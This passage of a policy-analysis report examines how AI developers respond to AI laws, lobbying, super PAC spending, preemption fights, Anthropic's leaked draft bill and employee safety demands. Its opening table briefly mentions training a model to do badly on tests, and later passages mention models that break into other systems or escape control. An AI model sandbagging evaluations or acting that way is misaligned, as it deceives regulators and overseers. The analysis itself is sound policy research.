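| Present commercial work as scientific research | Exemptions | Hypothetical here. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling rules |
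| Call a model open source while withholding important parts | Exemptions | Observed among AI developers, but not shown to be a response to the Act |
| Sell a product for schools as a general-purpose model | Categories | Possibly observed. Such products exist, but the motive is unknown |
| Use a large model to train a small one that stays below 10^25 operations | Categories | The technique is common, but its use to avoid the Act is hypothetical |
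| Choose tests on which a model looks weak, or train it to do badly on them | Categories | Hypothetical. Researchers have trained models to underperform on demand |

Training a model to fail its tests seems out of place on a list of lawful conduct. Yew and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen's software that reduced a car's emissions only during testing, for which the company paid billions in penalties. A developer that trained a model this way would be concealing its nonconformity, and a regulator would probably not accept that the developer had obeyed the Act's wording.

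Several of these methods are of little use to a frontier developer, because its main models exceed 10^25 operations by a wide margin and the open-source exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. The cost of compliance also gives it little reason to use these methods. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for a single system, which might matter to a startup but not to a company that spends billions on computing. A large developer has more reason to avoid delays, the disclosure of trade secrets and limits on what it may release.

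The method most relevant to frontier developers is probably choosing a model's category, because Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.1 had already placed a model outside the scope of their voluntary promises. Companies have less freedom to do this under the AI Act, since the threshold is a number and the Commission can classify a model itself, but the company still supplies the figure that is compared with the threshold. Uuk describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

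Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to rules based on risk categories in ways that move harm elsewhere, so compliance can rise without making anyone safer. That is possible, but Paz offers no data, and the argument would apply to almost any regulation. Food hygiene rules, for example, also create paperwork and lead restaurants to clean up for inspections, but they still prevent some food poisoning.

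### Whether coercion changed what developers do

Oliver's prediction about defiance has held so far. Even Meta, the AI Act's sharpest critic among the large developers, rejected only the voluntary code. Developers have resisted mostly by trying to change the rules, which Oliver's theory would allow while laws are still new. But a developer that acquiesces may treat its models differently, reveal more about them, or only produce more documents. For example, it might improve the security of its test environment, tell the AI Office how secure the environment already was, or write and file a policy on secure environments.

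The laws' clearest effect has been on what developers disclose. OpenAI reported an incident to a regulator under the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have answered questions they could have ignored two years earlier. Outsiders have learned less, because most of this information goes to officials in Brussels and Sacramento.

There is also some evidence of changed conduct. Anthropic said it would watermark Claude's text to comply with the Act, and a watermark changes the product itself. But watermarks have little to do with catastrophic risk, and one consultant told Axios that a lawyer could also recommend them as protection against lawsuits. On the duties that matter most for safety, nothing public yet shows that a developer tested a model more thoroughly, secured it better or delayed it because of a law. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it cited its own standards.

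Even if the laws have so far produced only paperwork, that paperwork can change conduct later, because a company that has described its safeguards to a regulator will find it harder to abandon them quietly. Developers may also have already been doing most of what the laws require, in which case even perfect compliance would change little.

Dated internal records would be the best evidence of whether the law changed a developer's conduct. If a developer added a test or tightened its security after its lawyers studied the Act, and gave the Act as the reason in its memos, the law changed its conduct. If the memos show only that it assigned someone to describe existing practice, the law changed its disclosure or paperwork. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their practices after the incidents, but their answers will be hard to interpret, because the embarrassment of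 hacking other organizations was reason enough to improve. A developer that had no incident and received the same questions in August would be a better case, because if it then made its test environments more secure, the law would be a more likely explanation.

The laws should make the largest difference to developers that did least voluntarily, such as Mistral and xAI. Researchers could test this by repeating the scoring that Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments and checking whether the gap between these developers and the others has narrowed. They could also compare models trained with just over and just under 10^25 operations. If developers test the larger ones much more carefully, the threshold is probably affecting their conduct. If an unusual number of models fall just below it, some developers are probably avoiding the Act.

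## How AI developers try to change the rules

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and, in the same year, ask Congress to override it. Oliver classed attempts to change the rules as manipulation, which she divided into co-opting, influencing and controlling. These categories describe what a company wants to achieve but not how it tries to achieve it. To classify the methods, researchers who study business and politics often use a typology that Amy Hillman and Michael Hitt published in 1999.

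### Information, money and constituents

Hillman and Hitt distinguished three ways a company can influence officials. It can give them information, mostly by lobbying. It can offer financial incentives, such as campaign contributions. It can also build a constituency by getting voters, customers or its own employees to press officials on its behalf. According to Voinea and van Kranenburg, a company can use any of these methods for a single issue, or it can cultivate officials for years to anticipate new rules.

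Each channel can serve any of Oliver's three tactics. The table shows this with invented examples about a restaurant owner who dislikes her city's calorie rule.

| Channel | Influence | Co-opt | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sends the council an estimate of what the rule costs | Hires the council's former nutrition adviser | Becomes the council's only source of figures on calories |
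| Financial incentives | Donates to candidates who already oppose the rule | Funds a critic's research center | Threatens to pay for the defeat of any councillor who votes for it |
| Constituency-building | Asks diners to write to the council | Gives the diners' association a seat on her board | Sets up and runs a diners' group that repeats her views |

The columns differ in how much freedom the other side keeps. A council that receives a cost estimate can still decide as it likes, but a council with no other source of figures has to rely on the owner's. Lobbying and campaign disclosures usually show the channel and the sum, so we can't tell from a large lobbying bill which column a company belongs in.

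### Changes to the state bills

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers probably welcomed both changes, since they have little to gain from staff having a broad right to report them and would rather follow one set of duties than two.

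We can't tell from an amendment alone who asked for it. A legislator may narrow a clause to win a colleague's vote, or because a lawyer thought it unworkable. To credit the change to a developer, we would want a letter from that developer requesting it, dated before the amendment. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 is evidence of this kind, though other people may have wanted the same changes.

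Amodei says he worked on a substitute for SB 1047, talked with governors and supported tighter laws in several states, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. This is his own account, and the legislators he dealt with could say how much of this work pushed toward stricter rules.

### The 2026 elections

People who run or invest in AI companies put money into the 2026 elections mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his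 wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

A rival network, Public First, launched some months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift for one part of a group's work can free other donors' money for another.

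Brockman made his donations personally, just as LeCun spoke for himself about SB 1047. The election spending is therefore attributable to the donors, and only the restricted gift came from Anthropic as a company, though much of the press described all this as OpenAI against Anthropic. Still, a company's president and chief executive are not ordinary private citizens when they pay to influence the laws that govern the company.

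#### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. By either count, the two networks spent over 40% of their primary money supporting or opposing Bores.

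Bores lost, but his defeat could not repeal the RAISE Act, which the governor had signed six months earlier, so the spending against him makes most sense as a warning to other legislators. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) similarly described the purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The method came from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had built up a large fund in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward its allies in both parties.

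This is the closest the AI industry's election spending comes to what Oliver called control, because the threat puts pressure on legislators' votes whether or not it persuades them. But the warning was muddled, since Bores lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

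#### Results in November

After June the networks spent much less. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table lists races in which one or both networks spent money. Its figures come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
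| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
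| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

White puts the AI money supporting Graham at nearly $4.1 million, somewhat below Stan's figure. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans in general, so these losses don't show that AI money puts voters off. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about AI data centers helped them in key races. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline," so the industry was at least a handicap in that race.

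A network's own win rate is no better as evidence, because the network can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Giving to sure winners may still be worth the money, since the legislator takes office with a reason to return the donor's calls. In Hillman and Hitt's terms, this is a relational use of the financial channel, while the campaign against Bores was closer to a transactional one.

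In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank, which is enough for it to threaten further spending.

Bot Mutiny, summarizing The Intercept's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. If the allegation is right, the network was concealing as well as influencing, because voters who saw its advertisements could not easily find out where the money had gone.

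### The attempt to override state laws

Both networks cared about Congress largely because of preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption usually argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law must preempt state law because a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." Opponents usually argue that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. If Congress overrides the states with a weak law and then does nothing for ten years, the states can't strengthen the rules in the meantime.

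On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

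Six days later Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). So Anthropic and Leading the Future could both say they favored a national standard while asking for nearly opposite things. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules to replace state laws, while Anthropic would accept the loss of state laws only in exchange for something stronger.

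Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, but not child safety laws. Congress had still not decided in December whether to preempt state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2 event where a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate argued over preemption. A simple freeze on state laws has probably become harder to pass since the Democrats won Congress in November.

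### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had built its reputation by asking for tough rules, and most of the draft's angriest critics also want tough rules.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government stop a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, check developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer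 could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The federal law would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

#### What the critics objected to

The fullest criticism of the draft, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), compares it with the FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER sets standards for evaluators and requires them to hold a license, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would then compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

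The court procedure drew the strongest reaction. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This omission would probably lead judges to block fewer models, even if the department's petitions described that harm, because judges would be required to consider only the harm from blocking.

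The word "imminent" could matter just as much. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives a novice usable help with making a pathogen. The developer could argue that the danger is serious but not imminent, because nobody is known to be planning an attack. Once somebody is known to be planning one, a court order may come too late.

Calvin also thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, since it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim found this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark expects AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

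Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on developers' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. A company that only wanted to weaken regulation would have had little reason to include them.

#### How Anthropic explained it

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's published policy proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few of them. He defended some preemption as necessary to get a bill through Congress, because some members won't vote for one that leaves the states free to regulate.

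He also said Anthropic would rewrite the language on preemption, which he called "not precise enough," to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He conceded less on blocking models, comparing the procedure to emergency orders against unsafe workplaces and chemicals and saying that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse.

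Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where regulators can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that even under the workplace law Cimino had in mind, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the company.

Anthropic's worry about abuse is understandable, because the Defense Department had spent much of the year trying to cut the company off from government business. Hashim read the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Self-protection explains the draft better than indifference to safety does. But a procedure designed to restrain a hostile administration would also restrain a responsible one and protect every other developer, including those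 that Anthropic considers careless.

On December 7 Amodei gave a somewhat different account. According to EconoTimes, he said that he had not read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the language on preemption was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join the company's lobbying in the coming months.

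Two explanations fit these facts. Anthropic may have wanted weaker rules than it asked for in public and retreated when Politico exposed the difference. Or its Washington staff, who regularly work with legislators opposed to regulation, may have written what they thought could pass without checking it against the company's stated position. Crilly and colleagues would call the first "faking it" and the second "muddling through." The June statement to Congress and the draft's stronger provisions favor the second explanation. But the draft was confidential, and Cimino at first defended most of it as Anthropic's considered view, which favors the first. Seeing the instructions his team received before drafting would help determine which is right.

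Either way, the draft was a form of influence through information. The promise to rewrite it is a concession to the critics, but only in words until Anthropic fulfills it by producing the new text.

### Why a lawsuit is a different response

A company can also sue to overturn a state AI law it dislikes. In the typology, the suit counts as defiance and lobbying Congress counts as manipulation. This distinction may seem pedantic, since the company may want the same outcome from both.

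A company that sues over a rule argues that the rule is already invalid, for example because it violates the Constitution, so the company need not obey it. A lobbyist can accept that the rule is valid and ask for a different one. A plaintiff also has to state its case openly, against an opponent, to a judge who must give reasons, whereas a lobbyist can make a case privately to an official who need not explain anything. Anthropic's suits against the Defense Department were challenges in this sense, but its draft bill was not, even though the bill would have overridden SB 53, a law that already bound the company.

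A developer that files the reports California requires while asking Congress to preempt that requirement is complying with the law and trying to change it, so the record should have an entry for each. If the developer stopped filing because it expected Congress to act, that would be defiance.

A company can also challenge and bargain at the same time by using a lawsuit to improve its position with legislators. The suit is still a challenge, and any offer to drop it in return for concessions is bargaining.

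### Informing lawmakers and capturing them

Many people would object to classifying any of this as resistance, because asking for a law to change is ordinary democratic participation. Developers know things about their models that legislators do not, and a law written without them might require tests that nobody can run. Some of the lobbying was also for stricter rules. Public First spent money on candidates it thought would regulate more, and Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws in place until it had something better.

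The objection is right about participation, but it should be possible to distinguish the kinds that help lawmakers decide from the kinds that make it harder.

Dorobantu, Kaul and Zelner (2016), in *Non-Market Strategy*, distinguish incomplete institutions, whose rules have gaps that hinder everyone equally, from captured ones, whose rules favor some parties over others. A developer that helps a legislature define a "safety incident" is filling a gap. If it gets a definition that excludes its own incidents, it has moved the law toward capture.

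Under this test, a demand for stricter rules can also be an attempt at capture. The investor David Sacks has argued that safeguards for advanced AI could burden small companies and independent developers more. That would benefit a large company that can afford the safeguards. This argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger against a rule that applied to everyone who trains or modifies a model above a certain size.

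It is hard, though, to judge a company's attempt to change a rule by its effects alone, because almost every rule favors somebody and people will disagree about whether it should. The company's methods are often easier to establish. It matters whether lawmakers could check the company's claims with another source, whether they could refuse without the company retaliating, and whether the company asked for the same things in private as in public.

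Anthropic's draft does fairly well on the first two counts. Anthropic says congressional offices asked for the text. Those offices also had the FRONTIER Act to compare it with, and nothing suggests that Anthropic threatened anyone who turned it down. The draft does badly on the third count. Private circulation had not led to a promise to revise it, but public criticism did within three days of the leak. The draft's content also carries a risk of capture, since the government would have learned about a developer's models mainly from an evaluator the developer chose and paid.

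The campaign against Bores fails the second test, because a legislator who expects $8 million of hostile advertising is less free to vote for a safety bill, whatever he thinks of it. Hoping for $15 million of friendly advertising also makes a legislator less free to vote against one, so anyone who objects to the hostile spending should be uneasy about the friendly spending too, even if they share Public First's view of the risks. The best defense of Public First is that it was responding to a threat someone else had made, and that legislators would have been even less free if only one side had been spending.

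### Whether "manipulation" is a fair word

Oliver's category of manipulation is much wider than the everyday meaning of the word, which is deceiving or exploiting people. It includes a company's signed letter to a senator, published on the company's website. Readers would take the sentence "Google manipulated the California legislature" as an accusation, and nothing in Google's public letter on SB 1047 would justify one.

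Hillman and Hitt's terms have the opposite fault. They can make deceptive tactics sound harmless, so someone who used only these terms would find it hard to say what was wrong with such tactics. "Information" sounds harmless even when the figures supplied are false, and "constituency-building" could describe paying for a citizens' group that has no citizens as members.

Oliver's names for individual tactics, such as "influence", are fairer than the name of their category, "manipulation". It is accurate to say that Anthropic tried to influence Congress by drafting a bill, and a reader can check this against the draft. Saying that Anthropic manipulated Congress would require evidence that it misled the offices that received the text.

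## How AI developers responded to safety demands from staff

Few people know how to train and test the most capable AI models, and frontier developers compete hard to hire them. Because developers depend on these people, Oliver's theory predicts that developers will usually comply with staff demands. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated Altman within days.

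Almost all staff made that demand at once, and it was not about safety. A developer can usually replace one researcher, so a single complaint threatens it much less. Most staff also hold equity (shares or a promise of shares), so they may lose money if a safety measure lets a competitor get ahead, and they can lose unvested shares if they leave. This suggests that a developer will conform to demands that most of its staff share and that cost it little, and resist demands that come from a few people and conflict with its commercial interests.

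### Computing power for OpenAI's safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI then had. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never kept this promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

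One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled the terms of the promise. Quartz noted that it could have meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Even 5% would have been more than twice the New Yorker's figure, although the percentages may refer to different totals.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research (Goldman, 2024). By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024), though some may have left for reasons other than protest.

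OpenAI's leaders dismissed the team's requests, but they left the public promise in place without giving the team the chips. This response to the outside world was decoupling, and it was also concealment if the leaders knew they would not keep the promise. The promise's terms were vague, so it is possible that nobody had planned to break it.

In late May 2024, soon after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman had dismantled the safety team only weeks earlier. At first the committee looked like an attempt to pacify critics. It became a more substantial concession in September, when Altman left it and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a model's release. But the Superalignment team had asked for computing power for research,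 which a committee that reviews releases does not provide.

### The exit agreements

The week Leike resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes both Vox and Altman).

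Employees raised concerns after the report, and OpenAI changed its position within days. On May 23 it told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

This is the clearest case of staff getting what they wanted, and it counts as compliance. It also fits the prediction, because the change required little of OpenAI and every employee had an interest in it, since anyone might leave one day. However, OpenAI released a majority of former employees, but perhaps not all, and anyone it had not released could not safely have said so.

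### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News. All the signers still employed at OpenAI withheld their names (TechRepublic), which suggests they did not feel safe signing publicly.

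The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes a third request, that companies support more openness internally. The fourth was that they not punish anyone who goes public after other channels have failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and much of what worried them was legal.

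OpenAI told Fox Business that it agreed with the letter's call for government action, and it pointed to its anonymous hotline. The company conceded little, since the action it endorsed was for governments to take and the hotline already existed.

OpenAI went further in October 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns. The policy forbids retaliation against staff and confirms that they may report to government agencies. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. But OpenAI has not publicly promised to protect people who take confidential information to the press as a last resort, so its response overall was a compromise.

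The thirteen signers probably did not bring this about alone, because several US senators had also questioned OpenAI about its agreements that summer. One signer, William Saunders, took the letter to the Senate and testified in September that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own (Saunders, 2024).

### Letters about military uses

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided." It asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the companies' models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios counted more than 200 signers on February 27 (*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Engadget counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google (*Google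 and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*), and TechRadar later reported nearly a thousand (*Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits (The Decoder).

OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Depending on the contract's wording, the company either gave the staff who had signed the demand much of what they wanted or dismissed it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

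Google made its own deal with the Pentagon. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that by May a letter to Google's management opposing military uses had about a thousand signatures. Google kept the deal, which amounts to dismissing the demand.

Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. One person Fortune interviewed said the company had learned from Maven to close many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. If Google closed them for that purpose, it was using what Oliver called control, because it reduced the power of the people making demands. Its purpose is uncertain, since companies also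 close mailing lists to stop leaks and quarrels.

The thousand signers were a small part of Google's workforce, and few of them threatened to leave. The Pentagon, by contrast, had contracts to offer and had just shown what it would do to a company that refused.

### The union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's British staff applied more formal pressure by asking Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Of the CWU members who voted, 98% backed the request, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The organizers wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI (Middle East Eye). Recognition would cover about 1,000 people (Fortune, 2026).

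Google openly rejected voluntary recognition two weeks later but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a binding ballot. A CWU officer said Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise," while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). The talks would count as pacification if the CWU's account is right, or as bargaining if Google's is.

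In early December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff at 1,200 and expected a vote on union recognition soon. Organizers want an agreement that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds. Winning the vote would not guarantee one, because British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holiday. But the union could use bargaining over those subjects to press Google on military work. A strike by 1,000 researchers would test the dependence hypothesis much better than a letter does.

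Others have resigned instead. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. The BBC spoke to several other objectors, some of whom had recently left (Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). There is no sign yet that Google has given up a military contract because of the union or the resignations.

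### Resignations over safety

Public resignations over safety became more common in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who worked on safeguards left both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week in February. The resignation that drew the most attention came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, left Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

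Coxon had unusual support from colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both.

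Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Within days, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match a promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

Both chief executives acquiesced in words, and some changes in conduct followed. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

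It is much less clear that Coxon caused any of this. In his essay, Amodei began his explanation with how fast AI had advanced since the summer, and Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The resignation may only have made it harder for the companies to postpone a decision they were already considering.

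#### A letter that executives signed

Six weeks before Coxon left, employees of the leading developers had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research if necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It had 1,134 signers at its launch and more than 1,300 by the time Nolan wrote about it. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

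Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)). The endorsements are hard to count as concessions to staff, because the letter asked nothing of the companies and their leaders had signed it. They are better classified as attempts to influence the government. Schulman, who also signed, did not want developers to wait for the government before they started designing ways to slow down.

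Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, partly in response to growing concern among staff. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions only a pause in some evaluations, which is a smaller step. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released, so the training pause was at most partial.

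### Taking concerns to the authorities

Staff can also take their case to officials who have power over the company. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's planned restructuring, which would have ended its nonprofit's control (Goldman (2025)). Two weeks later, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. This was a compromise, since the company still restructured. The former employees had little power over OpenAI, but the attorneys general could have taken it to court.

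Some whistleblowers now have legal protection. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each report to the person who made it. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since late 2025.

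The whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, would probably not qualify. It also does not cover posting on social media. However, California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and a large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its own safety framework. An engineer who reports such a departure to the attorney general may therefore have more protection than SB 53 alone provides.

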